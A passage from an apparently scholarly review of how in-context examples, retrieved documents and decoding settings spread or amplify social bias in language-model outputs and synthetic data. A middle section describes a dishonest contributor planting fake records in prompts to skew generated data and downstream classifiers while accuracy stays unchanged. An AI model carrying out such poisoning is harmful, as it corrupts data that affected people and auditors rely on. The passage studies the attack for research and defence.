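None of the sets changed which occupations the model treats as male or female. Across occupations, the bias with examples had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the bias in the next-token format, whatever the number or kind of examples. A correlation measures whether the pattern is the same and ignores its size. If every occupation's bias fell by half, the correlation would still be 1. The result therefore fits the finding that examples strengthen or weaken the stereotypes a model already has, and it doesn't show that they have no effect. Sivakumar and colleagues describe this as bias transfer and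 make no claim about its cause. (They also tried several prompts meant to remove the bias, and none worked consistently.)

When Sivakumar and colleagues chose 100 anti-stereotyped examples concentrated on the model's most biased occupations, the overall score fell to 15.13%. On sentences with a definite answer, the bias for many occupations reversed, so the model leaned against the stereotype. On ambiguous sentences, the bias weakened but kept its direction.

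### Who appears in the examples

Examples can also vary in which people they describe, whether or not they contain a stereotype. Aguirre and colleagues tested 12 models on occupations, hate speech and sentiment. Adding ten randomly chosen examples improved performance about 70% of the time and reduced fairness about 60% of the time. Their fairness score is 100 minus the largest gap in recall between groups, in percentage points.

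Part of the apparent loss of fairness comes from models that couldn't do the task without examples. On the occupation task, LLaMA 13B without examples had an F1 score of 11.5 out of 100 and a fairness score of 99.8, because it did badly on almost everyone. With ten examples, its F1 score rose to 74.2 and its fairness score fell to 82.0. Three stronger models, davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Flan-UL2, are better evidence of how examples affect a model that can already do the task. Across the three tasks, their fairness scores changed by between −10.7 and +12.8 points, with an average change of −1.5.

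Choosing examples from the same group as the person in the query didn't solve the problem. On hate speech, the average fairness score was 86.6 without examples, 78.9 with random examples, 80.0 with examples from the same group and 82.2 with a representative mix.

A newer study, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that examples usually narrowed the gap. It used GPT-4o-mini to predict income, reoffending and loan default from rows of the standard Adult, Compas and Credit datasets, written out as text. The table shows the size of the statistical parity difference with no examples, with 16 random examples, and with 16 balanced by group and outcome. The last column gives the average for four conventional types of classifier with no fairness correction.

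| Task | No examples | Random | Balanced | Conventional classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.156 | 0.181 |
| Adult, race | 0.213 | 0.124 | 0.151 | 0.098 |
| Compas, sex | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.015 | 0.284 |
| Compas, race | 0.608 | 0.393 | 0.551 | 0.287 |
| Credit, sex | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Credit, age | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.053 |

Random examples reduced the gap in five of the six tasks, but in the sixth they made it more than five times as large. Balanced examples produced a smaller gap than random ones in only two tasks, and the average gaps were almost identical, at 0.161 and 0.165. Even a selection containing only disadvantaged people with favourable outcomes gave an average gap of 0.187. These figures are absolute values, so they don't show whether such a selection reversed the gap.

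Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that, on the two Adult tasks, the parity difference was on average 138% larger when the test data had their natural mix of people than when groups and outcomes were equally common. Some earlier reports that examples make predictions fair had used test sets balanced this way.

The most direct support for the argument that unbalanced examples cause unfair predictions comes from *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well image-reading models diagnose glaucoma from eye images. For gender, race and ethnicity, the researchers measured how unequally the examples represented the groups and how much accuracy differed between the best-served and worst-served groups. The two measures had a correlation of 0.67, and they conclude that unbalanced examples directly drive the disparity.

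That conclusion goes well beyond the data. The correlation appears to rest on nine points, from three selection methods and three attributes. Ethnicity had both the most unbalanced examples and the largest disparities, but it also had the largest disparity when the prompt contained no examples. For Qwen2.5-VL, these zero-shot disparities predict the same nine values about as well as the imbalance does, with a correlation of about 0.71. Within race, the link even reverses, with the most unbalanced selection having the smallest disparity. Average disparity was 9.9 points without examples and 6.1 with random ones, so on the whole diagnoses were fairer with these unbalanced examples.

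Much larger shifts appear when every example shows the same gender and the answer is a gendered word. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) showed six models photographs of people at work with an unfinished phrase such as "The doctor and", and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. Without examples, MiniCPM-o 2.6 had an error rate 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples showing only women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men. On a related set of photographs, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight examples of men, but for 9.7% after eight examples of women.

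However, eight photographs of men also come with eight answers of "his". The models that Liu tested copied "cat" in much the same way after seeing it eight times, so Xiang and colleagues may have measured the effect of repeating a label more than gender bias. Their own results also suggest this. When they asked three of the models questions about photographs whose answers didn't depend on gender, the gender mix of the examples had almost no effect, and the gap in error rates varied by at most 1.82 points.

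The same study comes closest to the missing comparison between labels and free text, because the six models also wrote captions after examples with the same mixes of gender. Its results go against the hypothesis. In captions for photographs from the COCO collection, switching from eight examples of women to eight of men raised the error rate for women by at most 1.46 points, compared with more than 75 points for Qwen-VL's pronouns. But the two tasks used different photographs. The models could also write "a person" in a caption, which counted as correct, while the pronoun task forced them to choose. The caption score checked only the gender words, so it would have missed a stereotype elsewhere in the sentence.

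### Length as a test case

In most of these experiments, the examples interact with stereotypes that the model learned in training. Text length is a useful comparison because it isn't tied to social stereotypes. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, used seven two-label tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They chose 16 examples in which one label always came with short texts and the other with long ones, then tried the reverse. If a model uses length as a clue, it should make more mistakes on long texts whose correct label appeared only with short texts in the examples.

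Five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters showed this pattern. It generally began at about eight examples and usually became stronger with more, up to the 32 that Schoch and Ji tried. Among versions of OPT, susceptibility didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. On one dataset, an average length difference of only about three words between the labels was enough to produce the pattern. Schoch and Ji tried both pairings of length and label, so the models must have learned the link from the prompt rather than having a fixed preference for one label on long texts.

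This is strong evidence that examples can create a bias in chosen labels as well as strengthen an existing one. However, Schoch and Ji picked the longest and shortest texts they could find, and Xiang and colleagues used examples of a single gender. With ordinary mixed examples, the average effect on social bias is modest, and its direction varies with the model, the dataset and the examples drawn.

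## Bias from examples when the model generates records or text

When a model writes whole records, a skew in the examples reappears in the output quite predictably. The most detailed evidence comes from Recasens and colleagues, who tested four open models (Mistral-7B, Granite-8B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B) on standard tables, including the Adult data on income and the Compas data on reoffending. In each prompt, they gave the model example records, between 20 and 80 in the main results, and asked for a few new ones. They controlled what share of the examples came from a given group, or what share of a group had a given outcome, and measured how closely the new records reflected those shares.

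### A mixture of habit and examples

Recasens and colleagues describe the generated records as a mixture of what the model writes without examples and what the examples contain:

$$p_{\text{generated}} \approx (1-w)\; p_{\text{zero-shot}} + w\; p_{\text{examples}}$$

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the model ignores the examples, and at 1 it reproduces their proportions exactly.

Suppose that 10% of the people in a model's zero-shot records are Black, and that 50% of the people in the examples are. If the examples have a weight of 0.75, the new records will be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40% Black. The total variation distance from the zero-shot records is 0.40 for the examples and 0.30 for the output, so the output has moved 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 of the way towards the examples, which equals the weight.

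The researchers estimated this movement by varying the skew in the examples. At each level of skew, they measured how far the examples and the output were from the zero-shot reference, then fitted a line to the results. If the formula holds and the distance is total variation, the slope equals the weight.

The slope rose with the number of examples in all four models, as it would for a Bayesian predictor. In the simplest case, if its prior counts for as much as *a* examples and the prompt contains *k*, the weight on the examples in the prompt is *k*/(*k* + *a*). If *a* is 20, that weight is 0.5 with 20 examples and 0.8 with 80.

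For a simple proportion like the share of Black people, a mixture always lies between its two ingredients. The formula therefore can't produce a share more extreme than the one in the examples unless the model's own zero-shot share was already more extreme. It describes strong propagation, and it rules out amplification over the examples in most cases by assumption. (The fitted slope has no such limit, so a slope clearly above 1 would count against the formula.)

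### Group shares, outcomes and combinations

The simplest test varied how many of the examples described Black people or women. With 80 examples, the group's share of the new records rose linearly with its share of the examples in every model. With 20 examples, the output stayed closer to what the model generates by default. In an earlier version of the study, ten examples had almost no effect on Granite-8B's output, while 80 shifted it nearly in proportion to the group's share of the examples.

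Another test varied the share of women with a high income in the examples, rather than the numbers of women and men. Half of the men in the examples always had a high income. The prompt specified equal numbers of records for each group. In Mixtral-8x7B's records, the share of women with high incomes rose with their share in the examples, while the men's share stayed near one half. Of the four models, Qwen-70B followed the women's share most closely, and it also kept that share separate from the men's. In Mistral-7B's records, the men's share shifted somewhat along with the women's. The larger models were therefore more sensitive to the skew and better at confining it to women.

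This result helps compare records with labels because the prompt fixed the balance of women and men. The remaining bias was in the outcome, as in a label task, although the model still invented each person's age, education and job.

The most complex test planted a pattern that appears only when race and gender are combined. The examples gave high incomes more often to Black women and White men, and less often to White women and Black men. With invented numbers, the pattern looks like this:

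| Share with a high income | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Men | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both genders | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Statistical parity difference is zero for both gender and race, so an auditor who checks each separately will find nothing wrong. Granite-8B reproduced the pattern. Without the skew, it gave high incomes to roughly 30% to 50% of each of the four groups. As the skew increased, the rates for Black women and White men rose, while those for the other two groups levelled off or fell. The gaps between the groups' rates also widened when the prompt contained more examples.

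These results may look stronger than they would in ordinary use, because the main prompts told the model to "mirror the causal structure and feature-label distributions of the provided examples". A model that copied their skew was therefore following instructions. Recasens and colleagues repeated part of the work without that instruction, using Compas and the two smallest models. The gap between racial groups still grew with the skew in the examples, so the instruction was not the only cause. The test doesn't show whether the larger models would follow the examples as closely without it.

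### Whether the records exceed the examples

A further experiment lets us compare the bias of the generated records with that of the examples. Recasens and colleagues wanted to know what a dishonest contributor could achieve, since several people or organisations might contribute examples to one prompt. They used 80 examples and replaced some of the real records with plausible fake ones that always paired a chosen group with a chosen outcome.

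The table shows the targeted group's rate of that outcome minus everyone else's rate. (The paper subtracts in the opposite order, so its signs are reversed.) The first figure in each cell is for 80 real examples, and the second is for a prompt in which 60% of the examples were planted.

| | Adult: married American women, high income | Compas: African Americans, reoffending | Diabetes: people aged 21 to 30, diabetes | Thyroid: people aged 20 to 35, high risk |
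|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 0.17 → 0.59 | 0.13 → 0.33 | −0.21 → 0.03 | −0.22 → 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.15 → 0.23 | 0.19 → 0.43 | −0.25 → 0.02 | −0.44 → 0.08 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.17 → 0.33 | 0.14 → 0.41 | −0.33 → −0.12 | −0.14 → 0.11 |
| Qwen-70B | 0.11 → 0.36 | 0.51 → 0.85 | −0.70 → −0.20 | −0.39 → 0.21 |
| Examples with 60% planted | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The planted examples moved all 16 results in the intended direction, but in 13 of them the gap in the output was smaller than the gap in the examples. On Adult, the most responsive model reached a gap of 0.59, compared with 0.84 in the examples.

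The three exceptions are all on Compas. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B exceeded the gap in the examples by 0.07 and 0.05, differences small enough that another draw of 80 examples might reverse them. Qwen-70B's gap of 0.85 was more than twice the gap in the examples. The model had produced a gap of 0.51 from real records alone, so much of the excess was present without any planted examples.

The mixture formula does not easily explain the rest. It implies that the gap in the output should grow by at most roughly as much as the gap in the examples. Qwen-70B's gap grew by 0.34, so the formula would fit only if the real examples had almost no gap to start with. That is unlikely, because a classifier trained on the real Compas data predicts reoffending 13 percentage points more often for African Americans than for others. This one case may therefore be amplification in the strict sense, where a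 model exaggerates what its examples contain.

The study shows that bias propagates strongly from the examples to the generated records. It also shows amplification over the zero-shot baseline, since skewed examples moved the output away from what the model wrote without examples. It doesn't show that generated records are generally more biased than their examples. When Recasens and colleagues write that larger prompts "amplify" the skew, they mean that the output gets closer to the examples.

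The diabetes results also show why a parity gap doesn't always measure unfairness. Young people have diabetes less often than older people, and all four models reflected this when they had real examples. The planted records brought the gap closer to zero in every model, which made the data more equal but less accurate.

### Classifiers trained on the generated records

People often generate records in order to train another model. With only 80 real records available, language models are attractive for this. A classifier trained on their version of Adult had a macro-F1 score of 0.64 to 0.74 on real data, against 0.45 to 0.57 for four conventional generators. (Training on the full real dataset gave 0.85.)

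To see whether the bias carried over, Recasens and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on each synthetic dataset and tested it on data from real people. On Compas, it did. The gap in this table is how much more often the classifier predicted reoffending for African Americans than for everyone else.

| Source of training data | Gap, real examples | Gap, 60% planted | F1, real examples | F1, 60% planted |
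|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-70B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The gap grew by 0.17 to 0.30. F1 changed by no more than 0.03, so someone who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect the data. For Mistral-7B, the planted data even produced the more accurate classifier.

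Results on Adult were less consistent. With Granite-8B's records, the gap in the classifier's predictions rose from 0.10 to 0.28. With Mixtral-8x7B's, it fell from 0.16 to 0.14, although the gap in the records themselves had nearly doubled. The gap in Qwen-70B's records more than tripled, but the classifier's gap rose only from 0.09 to 0.11. Recasens and colleagues suggest that a classifier is more vulnerable when no small set of features predicts the outcome well. Compas is such a case, since even a classifier trained on the real data reaches only 0.62. On Adult, a classifier can rely more on features such as education and hours worked.

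Hiding race from the classifier reduced the problem on Compas but didn't eliminate it, because the planted records had also changed other columns correlated with race. A standard outlier filter caught most of the planted records but also threw out around half of the genuine ones.

The skew in the generated records is better established than the size of its effect on models trained on them. A separate comparison in the same paper tested four types of classifier on Granite-8B's Compas records. The random forest's gap fell from 0.52 to 0.41 instead of rising from 0.12 to 0.29, while the gap for the other three types rose by between 0.04 and 0.10.

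### Documents in place of demonstrations

Many systems put documents in the prompt alongside or instead of worked examples. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and inserts them before it. These passages may contain stereotypes, but they usually don't pair a question with its answer as worked examples do, so they give the model less of a pattern to continue. Experiments on retrieval are therefore indirect evidence about bias from in-context examples.

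*No Free Lunch* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) came closest to comparing how biased documents affect labels and free text. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models on three tasks, and increased the share of biased documents in the collection from zero to 100% in steps of 20 points.

- In the label task, the model predicted whether an American student had a high or low reading score. The biased documents were student records in which every girl scored high and every boy scored low.
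- In the question-answering task, the model chose between two people and "unknown" in questions from BBQ, a benchmark about stereotypes. The biased documents were unclear situations followed by the stereotyped answer.
- In the free-text task, the model continued a conversation in which somebody had introduced themselves, for instance as a Catholic grandmother. The biased documents were conversations that a toxicity detector had scored above 0.5 out of 1.

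In all three tasks, most models became less fair as the share of biased documents rose, and a share of 20% was enough to produce biased answers. The results can't show which task the biased documents affected most, because each task used different documents and measures. Average toxicity doesn't compare groups, so it would rise even if biased documents made the model's answers equally rude to every group.

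The study shows that the form of the answer can change which model looks fairer. The GPT models did better in conversation, while the Llama models appeared fairer in the two tasks with fixed answers. Hu and colleagues think the Llama models appeared fairer mostly because they didn't understand the questions. The Llama models answered fewer than half of the BBQ questions correctly, and a model that guesses has no consistent bias to detect. The smaller Llama model also refused to answer about 10% of the questions, and a refusal counted as unbiased.

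Documents also had an effect when none of them were biased. All four models became less fair at predicting reading scores, and the GPT models chose "unknown" less often on BBQ. Hu and colleagues suggest that extra information makes a model more confident, so it answers when it would otherwise have held back. Comparing biased documents with no documents therefore measures this effect and the effect of the bias together.

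A better comparison uses documents with opposite stereotypes. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, built collections of single sentences that either expressed a stereotype or turned one around. Their 16 models read ten of these sentences before each BBQ question. One question describes a man and a woman who were late for a board meeting and asks who the secretary was, and the right answer is "unknown". The score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that go against the stereotype. These are the scores for ambiguous questions about gender:

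| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Mixed | Anti-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Average of all 16 models | 7.3 | 15.6 | 7.1 | 2.0 |

Stereotyped sentences raised every model's score, and the average difference in scores between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was almost 14 points. Mixed sentences raised some models' scores and lowered others, so on average they made no difference. When the question contained enough information to settle the answer, the documents mattered much less.

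Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala write that bias in the documents is often amplified in "the generated texts". However, the models only chose between three answers, so this is evidence that biased context can change a label considerably. They measured amplification against a prompt without documents. Although all ten sentences in the stereotyped condition expressed a stereotype, the models gave stereotyped answers only about 16 percentage points more often than the opposite answers.

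In the three models tested for this, the bias score rose sharply with the first three retrieved sentences, then levelled off or fell after about five. The search puts the most relevant sentences first, so each additional one is less relevant to the question. In Recasens and colleagues' prompts, all the records were equally relevant, which may be why the effect kept growing up to 80 records.

Ordinary documents can have large effects too. In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to say whether they agreed with each of 1,000 stereotyped sentences and briefly explain why. Before each sentence, the models read three passages from web pages or Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of sentences they agreed with when the passages came from web pages. BM25 searches by matching words, and Contriever by similarity of meaning.

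| Model | No documents | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 | 40.7 | 57.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 37.4 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9 | 15.2 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8 | 22.7 | 22.6 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The three small models agreed with more stereotypes when given the passages, and the others agreed with fewer. *The Other Side of the Coin* attributes this to size, on the grounds that larger models are better at evaluating the passages. But the smallest model may have failed to follow the question once the passages were added. It answered only about 12% of factual questions correctly with Contriever's passages, and it agreed with 57% of the sentences, which is close to chance. A test with irrelevant passages of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

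The models in this experiment wrote their own answers, but the score counts only the "yes" or "no", not the reason. A model could reject a stereotype, give a stereotyped reason, and still get a perfect score.

The straight-line relationship in generated records has a close counterpart in forced choices. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked four open models questions with two equally good answers. For example, a question might offer a man and a woman who both had the occupation it asked about. They controlled the probability that the document at each position in the prompt favoured one group, and found that a weighted sum predicts the bias of the answers fairly well:

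$$R \approx c + w_1E_1 + w_2E_2 + \dots + w_kE_k$$

Here *R* is the bias of the answers, *Eₚ* is the bias of the documents at position *p*, and *c* is the bias that remains when the documents are balanced. The fitted weights correctly predicted results for new combinations of documents in 17 of 24 settings. Each position mattered less when the prompt contained more documents. A few positions had negative weights, so a document favouring women in one of those positions made the model slightly more likely to choose the man.

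If the documents at every position are equally biased, the sum of these weights, like the slope for generated records, measures how much the bias of the output changes when the bias of the prompt changes. The linear pattern is therefore not unique to generation, and any difference between labels and records would have to be in the slope. The published slopes can't show whether there is such a difference, because Zhao and colleagues used different material and a different measure of bias.

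### Stories and dialogue

A table row differs greatly from a story. The model writes the row token by token, but the prompt sets the columns, and the biases that Recasens and colleagues measured are in columns with very few possible values, such as gender, race and income. Each of these values works rather like a label. A story could express the same stereotype through who speaks, who gets rescued or which adjectives describe whom.

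Research on stories has mostly varied the request rather than the in-context examples. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) had models write children's stories with and without a stereotyped trait, such as "over-emotional", in the prompt. Without a trait, the models favoured male characters. Adding traits without identifying them as stereotypes reduced this preference. A stereotyped trait can therefore make the numbers of male and female characters more equal, perhaps because it introduces women into stories that would otherwise have been about men. If bias is measured only by counting characters, this would appear to be an improvement even if all the added women fit the stereotype.

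*Once Upon a Bias* (2026) compares bedtime stories from requests that differ only in whether the story is for a daughter or a son. It adjusts for story length, since longer stories have more room for any kind of word. Researchers could test the effect of demonstrations in the same way by keeping the request constant and changing the gender roles in a few sample stories.

No published study appears to have done that for stories or dialogue. The closest result in free text is the captioning experiment by Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, in which the gender mix of the examples made little difference.

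## How choosing, sampling and searching turn probabilities into output

In-context examples change a model's probabilities, but most experiments measure only its output. Decoding, the rule that turns probabilities into text, can make the same shift look enormous or hide it completely. This matters when comparing labels with generated text, because researchers usually take the likeliest label but let the model sample when it writes. (If a model always took the likeliest token, asking it repeatedly for new records would produce the same records each time.)

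Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. Sampling draws tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Beam search extends several candidate texts in parallel and returns the one with the highest total probability.

### One shift under different rules

Suppose a model must describe Sarah as either a "nurse" or a "doctor", and stereotyped examples raise the probability of "nurse" from 0.60 to 0.75. A model that always picks the most likely answer writes "nurse" with or without the examples. If the examples instead raise the probability from 0.45 to 0.60, that model switches from never writing "nurse" to always writing it. A model that samples from these probabilities writes "nurse" 15 percentage points more often, on average, in both cases.

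| Probability of "nurse" | Picking the likeliest | Sampling | Sampling at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 → 0.75 | 100% → 100% | 60% → 75% | 69% → 90% |
| 0.45 → 0.60 | 0% → 100% | 45% → 60% | 40% → 69% |

Temperature is a setting between the two rules. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_T(y) \propto p(y)^{1/T}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 amounts to picking the most likely answer. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1.

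Picking the most likely answer therefore hides probability shifts that stay on one side of the threshold (0.5 when there are two answers) and exaggerates shifts that cross it. This may partly explain why the gender of the people in the example photographs moved Qwen-VL's pronouns by more than 75 points, since that experiment compared the probabilities of "his" and "her".

The two errors can cancel out over a whole test. If the starting probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a rise of 0.15 moves the items that began between 0.35 and 0.50 across the threshold. These items make up 15% of the test, so picking shows an average rise of 15 points. Sampling shows a rise of about 14 points, because items that start above 0.85 can't rise by the full 0.15.

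Thresholds alone therefore can't support the hypothesis. They make labels look less responsive than sampled text only if most test items lie far from the threshold, for example because the model already strongly favours the stereotyped answer. If most items lie close to the threshold, labels look more responsive. A researcher can also sample labels or have a model write a story greedily, so neither rule is specific to one form of answer.

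Other common settings also add thresholds. Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. If *p* is 0.9, "doctor" appears 15% of the time when its probability is 0.15, but never when its probability is 0.08.

Beam search can favour an answer because it has one standard wording. Suppose a model describes Sarah's job as "nurse" with probability 0.45, "senior doctor" with 0.33 and "senior registrar" with 0.22. Greedy decoding starts with "senior", the more likely first word, and produces "senior doctor". Beam search compares complete answers and returns "nurse", although the two answers in which Sarah is a doctor have a combined probability of 0.55.

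### Why calibrated samplers stay stable

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies what happens when models train on data that earlier models labelled or wrote. In one example, a set of photographs shows female health workers who could be either nurses or doctors, and two thirds of them are labelled "nurse". If the pictures don't show which they are, a classifier is most accurate when it labels every one of them a nurse. A model that samples its labels would keep the share at two thirds. The next model trains on these labels, so it learns the exaggerated share from the classifier's labels and the original share from the sampled ones.

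Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias of the model's output differs from that of its training data by no more than a small error, δ. They then consider a dataset that grows in rounds, with *m* new examples from people and *k* from the latest model each time. Their theorem limits how far the model's bias can drift from that of the original human data, however many rounds there are:

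$$\text{drift} \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The limit comes from a balance between the two sources. Call the long-run drift in the training data *B*. The human examples have no drift, and the model's examples have at most *B* + δ, so in the worst case

$$B = \frac{k}{m+k}(B+\delta), \quad\text{which gives}\quad B = \frac{k}{m}\,\delta$$

The model adds another δ to this, for a total of (*m* + *k*)/*m* times δ. The drift is therefore at most 2δ if models supply half of the new examples, and at most 5δ if they supply 80%. The proof assumes that the error doesn't increase as the dataset grows.

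Sampling keeps δ small in a model that has learned its data well. If the model's probabilities are within 0.02 of the true ones in total variation distance, the average of any measure scored from 0 to 1 will be within 0.02 of its true value when outputs are sampled, but not necessarily when the model always picks the most likely answer.

In the text experiment, GPT-2 small completed sentences from the web, and 80% of the new training examples in each round came from the model. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. With nucleus sampling, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, it was 2.5 before any feedback, about six times as high, and rose to 5.7, which exceeded the limit they had estimated from the first model's error.

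The results for toxicity were different. Both methods began with 14.5% toxic completions, compared with 23% in the data. The rate stayed at 14.5% with nucleus sampling but fell to 11.5% with beam search. Search tends to exaggerate whatever is most typical, which here is non-toxic text.

The largest increase in a social bias came from a classifier. In photographs of activities that mostly showed women, 70% of the people were labelled female in the data, but the first model labelled 90% as female and later ones up to 97%. In activities that mostly showed men, the bias grew in the other direction. Another classifier, trained on pictures of which half were dogs, also picked the most likely label but raised the share of dogs by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds. It could recognise most of the pictures, and earlier research suggests that classifiers that fit their training data perfectly make errors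 in roughly the proportions of that data. Choosing the most likely label therefore amplifies bias mainly when many cases are ambiguous and the model resolves them all the same way.

These models learned from the data through retraining, not from a prompt. Still, the results are evidence against the general idea that writing amplifies a skew more than labelling does.

### Decoding settings and measured fairness

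*An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) varied the decoding settings of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo without changing the models themselves. The models continued phrases such as "The man worked as", and a classifier rated how positively each continuation portrayed the person. When only the top-k setting changed, the share of GPT-2's texts about Christians that were rated negative ranged from 17.4% to 36.3%. In one comparison of GPT-2's texts about Christians and Muslims, the group portrayed more favorably changed when top-p passed about 0.65.

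More random settings produced more negative text but smaller gaps between groups. As the temperature rose, the share of negative texts increased from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men. The gap shrank from 11.0 points to 4.8 only because the share rose more for women, so a fairness score based on the gap alone would improve even though texts about both groups became more negative.

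*Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) found almost the opposite ranking. On measures where zero means no bias, beam search scored best, followed by greedy decoding, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling. But this is also the order from least to most varied text, and none of the measures accounted for variety. When the paper compared ratios between groups directly, search and sampling gave similar results.

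Newer results on temperature are also mixed. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the bias rate of standard models from 0.51 to 0.43, with some loss of code quality, but made little difference to a model with built-in reasoning. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), no single temperature minimised bias across all the models. *FAIRGAMER* (2025), which tests video-game characters, found that going from 0 to 1 improved DeepSeek-V3.2's fairness score by about 5% at most. In *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers stereotypes in Nepal, the same increase raised agreement with biased statements from 0.36 to 0.43. The worked example suggests that the direction can vary because sampling produces some answers that would never appear if the model always chose the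 most probable one, and these may or may not be the stereotyped ones.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced gender bias from training data to output in OLMo 7B, an earlier relative of the model whose training stages Gadhia and colleagues compared. They counted gendered words associated with 220 occupations in a sample of the training data and in more than three million generated responses. They measured bias as the average total variation distance from an even split between women and men.

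| Source | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0.25 |
| Base model | 0.35 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.21 |
| After further preference training | 0.25 |

The base model exaggerated the shortage of women in its data, while the final model overrepresented women in most occupations. Part of the base model's exaggeration may come from the counting method, because Thaler and colleagues discarded responses that mentioned both genders but counted the training data sentence by sentence.

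Decoding seemed to matter little, since the decoding setting and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. However, all four settings used sampling, and the study did not test greedy decoding or beam search. The analysis could also miss amplification, because a decoding setting that makes nurses more often female and builders more often male can leave the overall share of women unchanged.

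### Evidence from diffusion models

In diffusion models, it is easier to separate what the model has learned from what its sampler does. An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained one on coloured digits, 90% of which had the colour assigned to that digit. The same trained model produced the assigned colours less than 90% of the time with few sampling steps and more than 90% of the time with many.

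Social stereotypes followed the same pattern. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a portrait of a lawyer, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as they increased the number of steps. Making the model follow its prompt or class label more strictly also increased bias. But the effect of the step count depends on the sampler. With an older, standard sampler, changing the number of steps did not amplify the bias in a set of face photographs.

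Some language models also work by diffusion. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested one called LLaDA on stories about workers in 60 occupations. Before LLaDA wrote anything, its probability that the main character would be a woman was 66% for a manager, but its default sampler produced a female manager in only 21% of stories.

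Che and colleagues found two causes. The default sampler draws a word for every blank but keeps only the draws with the highest probabilities, so it tends to discard a less likely pronoun. By their estimate, this can turn a 40% option into a 22% one. They fitted a line relating the log-odds of a woman in the stories to the log-odds in the model's own probabilities. A slope of 1 would mean that the stories follow the model faithfully, and the default sampler's slope was 1.80. At that slope, with no other shift, a rise from 0.60 to 0.75 in the model's probability becomes a rise from 67% to 88% in the stories. (Some of this came from a temperature of 0.5, since a sampler that ignored the drawn words when choosing which blanks to fill still had a slope of 1.53.)

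A steep slope can't explain the result for managers, because it would push 66% further up. The other cause is the order of writing: the sampler fills in the positions with the most confident predictions first, and this early text leaned male before any pronoun appeared. Che and colleagues tested this by completing partly written stories in the same random order. For occupations the model treated as balanced, 69% of the main characters were men when the early text came from the confidence-based order, compared with 49% when it came from a random order.

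The sampler can also affect which of several fixed answers a model chooses. In *Beyond Model Weights*, Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) had three diffusion language models reason in writing before answering questions about stereotypes. Across 24 sampling settings, every model's bias score changed by more than 40%, and the ranking of the models changed too. Training the models to be less biased lowered the average score but left much of this variation.

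None of these diffusion experiments put examples in the prompt, so we can only infer that samplers would change the effect of biased examples in the same way.

### When sampling behaves like a hard choice

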